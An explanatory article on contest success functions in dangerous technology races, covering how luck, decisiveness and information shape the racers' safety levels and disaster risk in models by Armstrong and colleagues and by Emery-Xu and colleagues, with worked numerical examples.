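# Contest success functions in technology races: how luck and information change who wins and how dangerous the race is

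## The race, the prize and the danger: what the model contains

A contest success function gives each competitor's probability of winning based on the performance of all the competitors. Social scientists use these functions to model wars and innovation races between firms. In a race to develop a dangerous technology, such as a new pathogen, weapon or AI system, a government or company can often go faster by taking fewer precautions. The contest success function determines how much this improves its chance of winning. The choice of function therefore affects both who wins and how likely the winner's technology is to end in disaster.

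The basic model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the team that performs best always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager turned this into a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online November 2023). They also added noise, which is everything besides performance that affects who wins, such as luck in research.

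### Being first, and what precaution costs

A state can strengthen its forces by adding more of what it already has or by replacing it with something better. The political scientist Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, called these quantitative and qualitative increases. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. France then concentrated on steam. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line, and Britain's remaining lead, 35 to 10, was in sailing ships. Britain then used its industry to pull ahead again. But Huntington concluded that innovation favours the numerically weaker power at least for a while, which is one reason a race for something new can remain undecided when a race in numbers would be over.

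The danger also differs, because the main risk in stockpiling existing weapons is war, while Emery-Xu and colleagues study races in which the work itself is hazardous. For example, a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. States have far more control over this kind of risk than over the outbreak of war, because they can choose to work more slowly and carefully, though they may lose the race by doing so. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to American uncertainty about how far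 Germany had got.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this the safety-performance trade-off. In AI it arises partly because computer chips used for one job are unavailable for others. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a lab's computing power among research on stronger models, research on making them safer, and service to customers. In an illustrative example from Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab that cuts its capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power reaches the end of the modelled period in 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay that may be enough to lose the race.

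In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

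Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the trade-off between safety and performance as a "safety tax" that varies from one technology to another. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed often, so its maker may lose little or nothing by making it safe. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, as Gan acknowledges. The race model leaves out such cases by assuming that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount.

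### The pieces of the model

Each racer starts with a **capability**, x, which is its ability to build the technology. Capability reflects things like wealth and expertise that a racer can't change during the race. The model draws each racer's capability independently and at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each racer then chooses a **safety level**, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). This number is also the probability that its technology works without disaster if it wins. What counts in the race is **performance**, k, which is capability minus safety:

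k = x − s

Suppose that racer A has capability 1.5 and chooses safety 0.9, while racer B has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.5. A's performance is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. A is the leader and B is the laggard, with a capability gap (Δ) of 0.6 between them. The performance gap (d) is only 0.2, because B makes up two thirds of its disadvantage by taking fewer precautions.

The **capability spread**, µ, determines how often a laggard can catch up by cutting safety. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a racer's performance. The average gap between two random capabilities is a third of µ. With µ = 6 the average gap is 2, so a typical laggard can't catch a fully cautious leader even by dropping every precaution. With µ = 0.6 the average gap is 0.2, and a modest cut in safety closes it. A large µ therefore describes a technology for which skill and resources matter much more than cutting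 safety.

The contest success function turns the two performances into chances of winning. In the 2013 model, A is certain to win because 0.6 is more than 0.4. In the 2023 model, A is only the favourite, and a parameter called **decisiveness**, m, sets how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is pure luck, and as m grows without limit the race approaches the 2013 model. With m = 2, A's lead of 0.2 gives it a chance of about 60 percent.

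Each racer values the three possible outcomes on the same scale. Winning safely is worth 1. Disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If the rival wins safely, the racer gets 1 − η, where η is **enmity**, the amount a racer loses when its rival succeeds. At η = 0 a racer doesn't care who wins, and at η = 1 it regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmity above 1, where a racer would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

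If p is A's chance of winning, A's expected payoff is

p × s(A) + (1 − p) × (1 − η) × s(B)

With an enmity of 0.5 and the numbers above, A wins safely with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and B wins safely with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A values its own safe win at 1, B's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, so A's expected payoff is 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.64. B's is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.47.

### Disaster risk

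Disaster risk is one minus the winner's expected safety level. In the example, A has a safety level of 0.9 and wins 60 percent of the time, while B has a safety level of 0.5 and wins 40 percent of the time. The winner's expected safety level is therefore 0.74, and the disaster risk is 26 percent.

If A instead wins nine times in ten and both safety levels stay the same, the risk falls to 14 percent. It would also fall, to 18 percent, if A's odds stayed at 60 percent and B's safety level rose to 0.7. The contest success function affects the risk in two ways. It sets the weight of each racer's safety level in the average, and it influences the safety levels that the racers choose. A greater role for luck can raise the risk through the first effect and lower it through the second, because careless laggards win more often but carelessness becomes a less reliable way to win.

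In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because Armstrong and colleagues count a team that rushes to a disastrous AI before anyone else as the winner. The assumption fails when losing projects are also dangerous, for example because each runs its own hazardous tests. If A and B could each cause a disaster independently, as in one version of the model that Jensen and colleagues use, there would be no disaster only if both teams avoided causing one. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the risk would be 55 percent instead of 26 percent.

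### Equilibrium

Game theorists usually predict what safety levels the racers will choose by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer would gain by changing only its own safety level.

In an example with an enmity of 0.8, two racers have equal capability and each knows the other's. With m = 5, a lead of 0.1 in performance raises a racer's chance of winning from 50 to about 62 percent. If both take complete precautions, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If one cuts its safety level to 0.9, its expected payoff rises to 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.63 and its rival's falls to 0.49. The rival can raise its payoff to 0.54 by making the same cut, which lowers the first racer's to 0.54 as well. Each then wins half the time, as before, but there is now a 10 percent risk of disaster.

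Further cuts in safety still benefit a racer, but by less and less. A small cut hurts a racer only if that racer would have won anyway, so the expected loss is the size of the cut times the racer's chance of winning, which is one half when the two are level. The expected gain is the increase in that chance times the difference in value between winning and letting the rival win. When both have safety level s, that difference is s − (1 − η)s, or ηs. With η = 0.8, it falls from 0.8 when both are fully safe to 0.4 when both are at 0.5, because winning is worth less when disaster is more likely.

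At 0.5 the two sides balance. Each racer expects a payoff of 0.30 and would get about 0.29 by moving to either 0.4 or 0.6. The race therefore settles at a disaster risk of 50 percent. Both racers would be twice as well off if both took complete precautions, but neither can bring that about alone.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach equilibrium through a sequence of small cuts like this one. In the model itself, each racer chooses only once and can't watch the others and respond, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class it among static games with once-and-for-all decisions. In a real race that lasts for years, the racers have chances to threaten, reassure and retaliate, which a model with a single choice can't capture.

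### What the racers know

The racers in the last example knew each other's capabilities. With this **public information**, a racer can adjust its safety level to the gap between itself and its rival. Open demonstrations can make information public, as the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 did, and so can very good spying.

Under **private information**, each racer knows its own capability but only the range from which the model draws its rival's. An equilibrium is then a rule that assigns a safety level to every capability a racer might have, such that no racer gains by departing from the rule while its rival follows it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think private information is closer to most real races between states, and give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities left off most maps.

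With **no information**, a racer doesn't know even its own capability, so it can't adjust its safety level to it, and equally placed racers all choose the same level. Armstrong and colleagues defended this odd-sounding assumption in 2013 by pointing out that AI researchers had a fair idea of their own resources but not of how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower limit on what states are likely to know.

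Racers don't know who will be lucky in any of these cases. A rival's capability is already settled when the racers choose their safety levels, and a spy or an inspector could in principle discover it. Noise is uncertainty about how the research will turn out. If m is low, two racers with full public information may still have no idea which of them will win. In a race without noise, capabilities and safety levels determine the winner, but racers with private information can't work out who it will be.

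The race for the atomic bomb involved both kinds of uncertainty. American leaders didn't know how much progress Germany had made. It was also unclear how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, with estimates from 1939 and 1940 ranging from one pound to 44 tons. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this range as a sign of low decisiveness, because nobody could say how much a given effort would improve the chance of success. Perfect intelligence on Germany would have removed only the first uncertainty.

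The distinction is less clear when racers don't know their own capability. A team that can't tell whether its resources suit the problem is in much the same position as one that must wait to see whether its research gets lucky. The explanation Armstrong and colleagues gave for the no-information case would describe noise almost as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues also combine capability and luck when they solve this case. They add the difference in the two racers' luck to a racer's capability and work with the distribution of the sum.

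## Choosing the function that turns performance into a chance of winning

In the earlier example with m = 5, a lead of 0.1 gave a racer a 62 percent chance of winning. That figure comes from the logistic contest success function, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use. If the racers' performances are k1 and k2, the first racer wins with probability

e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

where e is about 2.718. The expression simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−m·d)), where d is the first racer's lead, so the chance depends only on the difference between the two performances.

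Economists who study contests more often use a ratio function. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which firms or interest groups spend money to obtain a favour from the government. The first racer then wins with probability

k1^m / (k1^m + k2^m)

which depends only on how many times larger one performance is than the other. In the simplest case, m = 1, each racer's chance is its share of the total.

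The third option is Armstrong and colleagues' race without noise, in which racers who tie have equal chances. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the highest bidder takes the prize and the losers still pay their bids.

### The same performances under each function

The table shows the better performer's chance of winning.

| Performances | Ratio function, m = 1 | Logistic function, m = 0.05 | No noise |
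|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 160 and 140 | 53% | 73% | 100% |

Dividing both performances by ten leaves the leader's chance of winning at 60 percent under the ratio function, because its performance is still 1.5 times the laggard's. Under the logistic function, the leader's chance falls almost to 50 percent, because its lead shrinks from 20 to 2. If 100 is added to both performances instead, the lead is still 20, so the leader's chance stays the same under the logistic function. Under the ratio function it falls to about 53 percent, because 160 is only slightly more than 140 in relative terms.

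*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares ratio and difference functions for conflicts ranging from battles and election campaigns to sibling rivalry. Hirshleifer later discussed a case that is awkward for difference functions, which *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) quotes. If only the difference in numbers matters, 1,000 soldiers against 999 have the same chance of winning as 3 against 2. The simple ratio function gives the larger side a 50.03 percent chance in the first battle and 60 percent in the second, which is much easier to believe.

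### What the axioms require

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both the ratio function and the logistic function from axioms, general requirements that a reasonable contest should meet. For example, more effort must improve a contestant's chance, and two contestants who swap efforts must also swap chances. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the contest between any two parties depend only on their own efforts. Suppose three racers have chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the third drops out, the other two must keep their odds of 5 to 3, so their chances become 62.5 and 37.5 percent.

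Together these axioms mean that each racer has a score, which depends only on its own performance, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. One more axiom then determines how the score depends on performance:

- For the logistic function, adding the same amount to everyone's performance must leave the chances unchanged. Adding 1 must then multiply every score by the same factor, whatever the racer's starting point, because otherwise the odds between two racers would change. A score that grows by a fixed factor with every step is an exponential, e^(m·k).
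- For the ratio function, multiplying everyone's performance by the same number must leave the chances unchanged. Doubling performance must then multiply every score by the same factor, which makes the score a power, k^m.

Yu (2025) points out in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that these proofs only work with three or more contestants. With two racers there is no third party, so the independence axiom rules nothing out, and many functions of the lead besides the logistic meet all the other requirements. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states, so the axioms support their logistic function only if the same rule would still hold when a third state joined.

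The independence axiom is also doubtful for research. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are trying different approaches, and then C, who is just as strong, enters with B's approach. If B's approach is a dead end, C fails too. C's entry should therefore hurt B much more than A. In the extreme case, A would keep its 50 percent chance of winning while B and C shared the rest. But the axiom requires C to take equally from both, leaving each of the three with a one-third chance.

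Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object that the usual axioms also give a contestant with no chance in a large contest no chance against a single opponent from it. A weak sports team may have no hope of winning a tournament and still beat another team in it. They replace the axiom responsible with one that allows this. For two contestants, the chance of winning is then one half plus half the difference between their scores, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. If the score is simply performance, a lead of 0.2 gives a 60 percent chance and a lead of 1 makes victory certain. Under the logistic function, no lead makes victory certain.

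The ratio function has its own problem, because it gives contestants who make no effort no chance of winning if anyone else tries. Yu therefore studies scores of the form b + k^m, where k is effort and b is a head start. With m = 1, a head start of 1 and efforts of 2, 1 and 0, the chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If everyone doubles their effort, they become 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, so scaling everyone's effort equally now changes the chances. Yu keeps a weaker version of the scaling axiom, which applies only to the part of a contestant's influence that comes from effort. In a technology race, b could stand for knowledge that a state has before starting a project.

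### Luck in the timing of discoveries

Another way to justify a contest success function is to describe how luck enters the race and work out the chances of winning from that. Suppose two labs, A and B, are trying to make the same discovery. Each month until one succeeds, A has a 6 percent chance of success and B has a 4 percent chance, regardless of earlier failures. If we ignore the small chance that both succeed in the same month, there is a 10 percent chance that one of them does, and six times out of ten it is A. These odds are the same every month, so A's overall chance of being first is 60 percent.

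When time is continuous, each lab's time to discovery follows an exponential distribution. A lab's chance of being first is then exactly its discovery rate divided by the sum of all the labs' rates. This is the simple ratio function if the discovery rate is proportional to effort, and the general one if the rate is proportional to a power of effort.

*Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models competition between firms as a race in which each firm's investment buys a random completion date and the firm with the earliest date wins the prize. The model also gives the chance that nobody has finished by a certain date. If A and B have discovery rates of 0.06 and 0.04 a month, there is a 42 percent chance that A has won within a year, a 28 percent chance that B has, and a 30 percent chance that the race is still open. A contest success function can include this third outcome by adding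 a constant to the sum of the scores, which acts like an extra contestant with a fixed effort. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has no such term, so somebody always builds the technology.

The exponential distribution makes these races memoryless, meaning that the knowledge firms have built up through past research has no bearing on their current research (Doraszelski 2003). *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) objects that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. This matters less in a model where each racer makes only one choice. But a memoryless race treats a team that has worked on a bomb for two years the same as an equally funded team that started yesterday, even though the first team normally has better prospects.

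Baye and Hoppe (2003) proved that, under certain conditions, rent-seeking contests with a ratio function are strategically equivalent to two kinds of innovation race. Players face the same incentives in the contest and the race, so results about one apply to the other. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) sets out these conditions.

In an innovation tournament, each firm pays for a number of experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea wins. If A runs six experiments and B runs four, each of the ten is equally likely to produce the best idea, so A wins 60 percent of the time. Unlike in the usual contest, the prize grows with the total number of experiments. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of five ideas is worth 0.83 on average and the best of ten 0.91. Baye and Hoppe showed that a suitable distribution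 of values can also reproduce a fixed prize, although firms can still run only whole numbers of experiments.

In a patent race, the first firm to make the discovery wins a prize of fixed value. Here the equivalence holds in the limit where firms don't mind waiting for the prize, provided that the prize is not too large and the exponent m in the ratio function is at most 1. Doubling a firm's effort doubles its odds of winning when m is 1, and raises them by less when m is smaller. The result therefore doesn't cover patent races in which a modest lead is nearly decisive.

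Economists commonly describe innovation races with contest success functions, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing Baye and Hoppe. But Baye and Hoppe's equivalence result concerns the ratio function, and it supports the logistic function only if discovery rates grow exponentially with performance.

### Luck added to performance

The logistic function follows from a different description of luck, in which each racer's result is its performance plus a random amount, and the better result wins. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the chances of winning are exactly logistic. The Gumbel distribution often describes the largest of many random draws, such as the highest flood in a century, so it is a reasonable choice for research in which only the best of many attempts counts.

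The result follows from the discovery times above. If a racer's discovery rate is e^(m·k), each unit of performance multiplies the rate by the same factor. Taking the logarithm of the racer's discovery time, reversing its sign and dividing by m gives k plus a random term with a Gumbel distribution that doesn't depend on k. The racer with the shortest time has the highest sum. A racer's chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the logistic function.

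The ratio and logistic functions therefore differ less than they appear to in the table. As Jia and colleagues note, taking logarithms turns one into the other. If each extra unit of performance stands for a tenfold increase in research effort, a logistic function of performance with m = 2.3 is identical to the simple ratio function of effort. Choosing between the two functions is largely a matter of choosing the scale on which to measure performance.

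The ratio function treats luck as multiplying performance, so the effects of luck grow with the size of the contest. In the logistic function, luck is added to performance and stays the same size however large the performances are, so it dominates a contest of 6 against 4 but matters less at 60 against 40. Ewerhart and Sun note in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that theorists have often assumed that luck multiplies performance, although adding it may be equally plausible, depending on the application.

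### What m measures

Under the logistic function, the odds in the leader's favour are e^(m·d). In the race model, dropping every precaution adds 1 to a racer's performance, so it multiplies the racer's odds by e^m, which is about 7 when m = 2 and about 148 when m = 5. If two racers are equally capable, but one takes every precaution and the other takes none, the careless one wins 88 percent of the time when m = 2 and more than 99 percent when m = 5.

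Greater decisiveness also means less luck. The difference between the two racers' luck has a standard deviation of about 1.8 divided by m, which is 0.9 when m = 2 and 0.36 when m = 5. How much this luck matters depends on the size of the leads. When m = 5, the race is close to a lottery if all the racers are within 0.05 of one another, but the leader is almost certain to win if they are 2 apart.

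In the logistic function, m means little without the unit of performance. Performances of 60 and 40 with m = 0.05 give the stronger racer the same 73 percent chance of winning as performances of 0.6 and 0.4 with m = 5. In the race model, the unit is the performance a racer gives up by taking complete precautions. In the ratio function, m has no unit, so an m of 2 does not represent the same level of decisiveness in the two functions.

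Emery-Xu and colleagues connect m with how well researchers understand the path to the technology. They expect a low m when a project requires rare expertise or a search through a wide range of ideas, and a high m when the project develops a new version of an existing technology. In models of war, the same parameter represents the advantage of attacking over defending.

As m grows, the logistic function approaches the function without noise. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when m = 5, 88 percent when m = 20 and 99.3 percent when m = 50. But however large m is, a small enough lead leaves the outcome close to even. With m = 50, a lead of 0.01 still wins only 62 percent of the time. The winning chances therefore converge for each given lead but not uniformly across all leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that such contests converge uniformly to the all-pay auction, which is too strong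 for the winning chances themselves. Noise still affects the outcome when racers are almost level, and these racers have the most to gain from a small cut in safety.

Earlier work on rent-seeking had mostly assumed that the outcome was either infinitely sensitive to effort or rather insensitive to it. *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) introduced a family of contests to cover the range between these extremes, and solved them at every level of sensitivity. A contestant's chance of winning rises in a straight line with their lead in effort until it reaches 100 percent. A steeper line means a more decisive contest, and a vertical one is the all-pay auction.

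### If luck has a different shape

Lazear and Rosen (1981) studied labour-market tournaments, in which employees compete for a promotion, with luck that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). This gives the probit function. Jia and colleagues suspect that the probit function is less common in work on contests because it has no simple formula. Convenience also played a part in the choice of Gumbel luck for technology races. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), describe using Gumbel luck as a common technique for solving difference contests exactly.

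The next table shows how much this choice matters. It gives the leader's chance of winning under four kinds of luck, adjusted so that a very small lead raises that chance by the same amount in each. The straight-line function comes from Che and Gale. The Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve but makes extreme luck far more common.

| Luck | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
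| Straight line | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal | 62.3% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel (logistic, m = 5) | 62.2% | 92.4% | 99.3% |
| Cauchy | 61.9% | 85.0% | 92.1% |

The shape of the luck distribution hardly matters when racers are nearly level, but it matters a great deal when one is a full unit behind. A racer that far behind never wins under the straight-line function, and wins less than once in a thousand races with normal luck, about once in 150 with Gumbel luck and about once in 13 with Cauchy luck. If the racers furthest behind are also the most careless, two models that give similar odds in close races can give quite different disaster risks in unequal ones. Data from close races alone would not show which model was right.

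Luck can also depend on what a racer does. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) models contests in which a contestant's effort raises the chance that its result comes from a good distribution instead of a bad one. For example, a government might spend money to find a good research team but still end up with a poor one. If a good team beats a poor one 90 percent of the time, and one government has an 80 percent chance of having a good team while its rival has a 50 percent chance, the first government wins 62 percent of the time. With two contestants, the benefit of extra effort doesn't depend on the rival's effort.

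In many contest models, a wide gap between the contestants discourages them, but in Kirkegaard's model greater inequality can encourage competition. An organiser who wants more total effort may do better to exclude a strong contestant in an all-pay auction, but a weak one in Kirkegaard's model.

### Which function suits a technology race

The race model defines performance as capability minus safety, so performance can be zero or negative. A racer with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.7 has a performance of −0.2. If its rival's performance is 0.6, the simple ratio function gives the rival a 150 percent chance of winning, which is meaningless. The logistic function works for any performance, and with m = 5 it gives the rival a 98 percent chance.

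The ratio function could be used if every score were given a head start, meaning a constant added to it. Performance in the model never falls below −1, so a head start of 1 would prevent negative scores. But the size of the head start is arbitrary, and it changes each competitor's chance of winning. With performances of 0.6 and 0.4, the leader's chance is 53 percent with a head start of 1 and 51 percent with a head start of 5.

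A more natural solution is to treat safety as a share of a racer's resources. A lab that spends 40 percent of its computing power on safety has 60 percent left for the race, and the remainder can't be negative. This version fits Gan's description of labs dividing up their computing power better than subtraction does. Taking logarithms leads back to the logistic function, where capability is the logarithm of a racer's resources and safety is subtracted from it. If one unit of performance represents a factor of ten, a racer that takes complete precautions keeps a tenth of its effort for the race.

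The functions also differ in when returns to effort diminish. Under the simple ratio function, each increase in effort adds less than the one before. Against a rival with an effort of 40, a racer that raises its own effort from 0 to 40 in four equal steps increases its chance of winning by 20, 13, 10 and 7 percentage points. Under the logistic function with m = 5, returns increase until the racer draws level with its rival and diminish only after that. A racer that starts one unit behind and catches up in five equal steps gains 1, 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, so a racer far behind gains almost nothing from a small increase in effort.

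Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic function lacks diminishing returns in this sense, but argue that winning is so important to states that this would not strongly influence their behaviour. They point out that the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966 to win the space race. This shows that a state may be willing to pay a great deal to win, but not how much the last dollar improved America's chances, which is what the shape of the function describes.

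The main reason given for choosing the logistic function is that the size of a lead matters. Scientists in the Manhattan Project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme both said that a rival's potential to catch up had pushed them to favour performance over safety. This is a good argument against the function without noise, in which a tiny lead is as good as a huge one, but not against the ratio function, in which the size of the lead also matters.

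The better test is whether a fixed lead should matter less as both sides grow. It should if performance is measured in raw inputs such as money, staff or computer chips. An extra 5,000 chips is a large advantage over a rival with 5,000 but a trivial one over a rival with a million, so a modeller who measures performance in chips should use the ratio function, or a logistic function of the logarithm. If performance measures progress towards the technology, so that a lead of one unit means being a year ahead, it is easier to defend a function that gives a fixed lead the same value at every level. Capability in the race model reflects both wealth and expertise, and Emery-Xu and colleagues don't say on which scale they measure it.

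The function without noise is the least realistic of the three for research, but it makes the race much easier to solve. When both racers know each other's capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues can derive a formula for the equilibrium safety levels only in the limit where m is infinite. For any other positive m, they have to compute the levels numerically.

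## Solving a race in which the best performer always wins

Without noise, the equilibrium safety levels have short formulas, which Armstrong and colleagues derived for any number of racers, n, under no, private and public information. The formulas for no and private information rest on the same balance as the earlier equilibrium example. A tiny cut in safety, ε, lowers a racer's expected payoff by ε times its chance of winning and raises it by ηs times the increase in that chance. In equilibrium the two effects are equal, unless the racers already take complete precautions.

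Suppose that racers A and B again have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.9, that their enmity is 0.8, and that µ is 1.6.

### No information

With no information, all n racers choose the same safety level, so the most capable one wins. Each racer has a 1/n chance of being the most capable, so the expected loss from cutting safety by a small amount ε is ε/n.

The cut changes the result only if the racer's capability is below its best rival's by less than ε. Wherever the best rival's capability lies, the chance of this is ε/µ, because every capability from 0 to µ is equally likely. The gain is therefore ηs × ε/µ, and setting it equal to the loss gives

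s = µ/(ηn)

with a maximum of 1. For A and B the formula gives 1.6/(0.8 × 2) = 1, so both take complete precautions. If µ were 0.8, they would choose 0.5, because close finishes would be twice as common and a cut would be twice as likely to pay.

### Private information

A racer that knows its own capability can choose more safety if it is strong and less if it is weak. The most capable racer still wins because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a racer would do better to destroy some of its capability if having more lowered its chance of winning. A racer with capability x therefore wins when all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). A very weak racer hardly ever wins, so it has almost nothing to lose by being careless.

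A small cut in safety now overtakes more rivals than it would with no information, because strong racers use part of their advantage to be safer, so their performances are closer together than their capabilities. If safety rises by a for each unit of capability, performance rises by only 1 − a, so a cut of ε overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by less than ε/(1 − a).

With two racers, the gain from the cut is ηs × ε/((1 − a)µ) and the loss is ε × x/µ. Replacing s with ax and setting the two equal gives ηa = 1 − a, so a = 1/(1 + η). The same steps for n racers give

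s(x) = x/(ηn − η + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. A chooses 1.5/1.8 = 0.83 and B chooses 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. A's performance is 0.67 and B's is 0.4, so A wins, with a 17 percent risk of disaster.

When enmity is 1, this race is equivalent to a sealed-bid auction in which only the winner pays. Capability corresponds to the value of the prize to a bidder, performance to the bid, and the safety level to what the winner has left after paying. The economists' name for this contest success function, the all-pay auction, is misleading here because a loser's carelessness doesn't harm it, since nobody uses its technology. In the sealed-bid auction with two bidders, each bids half of what the prize is worth to it. Two racers likewise turn half of their capability into performance and keep the other half as safety. With five racers, each keeps only a fifth.

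### Public information and the laggard's part in it

When all capabilities are public, the leader can work out how much safety it can afford before the laggard would try to overtake it. Suppose the leader's safety level is s. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − η)s. To win, it must make up the capability gap, Δ, by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and that level is then its expected payoff. Overtaking pays if

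s − Δ > (1 − η)s

which is the same as s > Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/η, or complete precautions if the gap is at least as large as η. With a higher level it would lose the race, and with a lower one it would give up safety for nothing.

A is ahead of B by 0.6, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. B gets 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 if it loses. It could win only with a safety level below 0.15, which would give it less than losing. If A chose 0.9 instead, B would get 0.18 by losing and almost 0.30 by winning, so it would overtake A.

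B never wins this race, but its capability determines how safe A is. If B's capability were 1.4, A could win with a safety level of at most 0.125, and the risk would be 87.5 percent. If B's capability were 0.7 or less, A would take complete precautions. A third racer weaker than B would make no difference, because it would have to give up even more safety than B to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the laggard's safety level, which is (1 − η)Δ/η when the gap is smaller than η. For B this is 0.15, which brings its performance to 0.75, equal to A's. If a tie gave each racer an even chance, A would want to be ahead by the smallest possible amount, but no such amount exists. They avoid this problem by treating the race without luck as the limit of races with less and less luck. As luck decreases, the performance gap shrinks to zero, yet the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

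The limit also rules out some other equilibria. B loses anyway, so if the leader wins ties, B could just as well choose a safety level of 0.05. A would then have to cut its own to 0.65, and neither could gain by changing its choice alone. But winning would then be worth 0.05 to B, and losing 0.13. With even a little luck in the race, B would sometimes win, so it would no longer be indifferent about its safety level.

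### The average risk

For A and B, the disaster risk is zero with no information, 17 percent with private information and 25 percent with public information. Other pairs fare differently. If B's capability were 0.7, for example, public information would remove the risk and private information would leave it at 17 percent. To compare the three conditions in general, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities that the model might draw. For two racers, the results are:

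- **No information:** 1 − µ/(2η) if µ is less than 2η, and 0 otherwise.
- **Private information:** 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + η)) if µ is less than 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3µ²) otherwise.
- **Public information:** 1 − µ/(3η) if µ is less than η, and η/µ − η²/(3µ²) otherwise.

When µ is small, these formulas follow from simple averages. The higher of two random capabilities averages 2µ/3, and a winner with private information puts a share 1/(1 + η) of its capability into safety. The gap between the two capabilities averages µ/3, and dividing that by η gives the leader's average safety under public information. When µ is larger, some winners take complete precautions, and extra capability can't make them any safer.

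| Enmity (η) | Capability spread (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk falls as µ rises in all three conditions. When µ is close to 0 and enmity is positive, racers take almost no precautions whatever they know, because a racer can beat almost any rival by cutting safety slightly. Armstrong and colleagues note that the technology largely determines µ, but suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

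Auction theory explains why private and public information are equally dangerous in the first row. With public information and an enmity of 1, the leader only has to match the most the laggard could bid, as in an open auction where the price rises until the second-last bidder drops out. By the revenue equivalence theorem, the winner keeps the same amount on average in an open auction as in a sealed one, and in the race that amount is the winner's safety level.

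The two conditions differ once µ exceeds 1, because safety levels are capped at 1. With µ = 2, the capability gap is greater than 1 in a quarter of races. The leader then takes complete precautions, but its surplus capability doesn't make the closer races any safer. With private information, the winner puts half its capability into safety. That half is never more than 1, so none of it is wasted. When enmity is 1, public information is therefore more dangerous only because it distributes safety less evenly, giving some leaders more room than they can use and others very little.

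### Why the risk falls faster under private information

When µ is large, a winner with private information takes risks only if its capability is below 1 + η. The winner is the stronger racer, so this requires both racers to be below that level, which happens with probability ((1 + η)/µ)². With η = 1 and µ = 4, that is a quarter of races. In those races the winner's safety level falls short of 1 by a third on average, so the overall risk is a quarter of a third, or about 8 percent.

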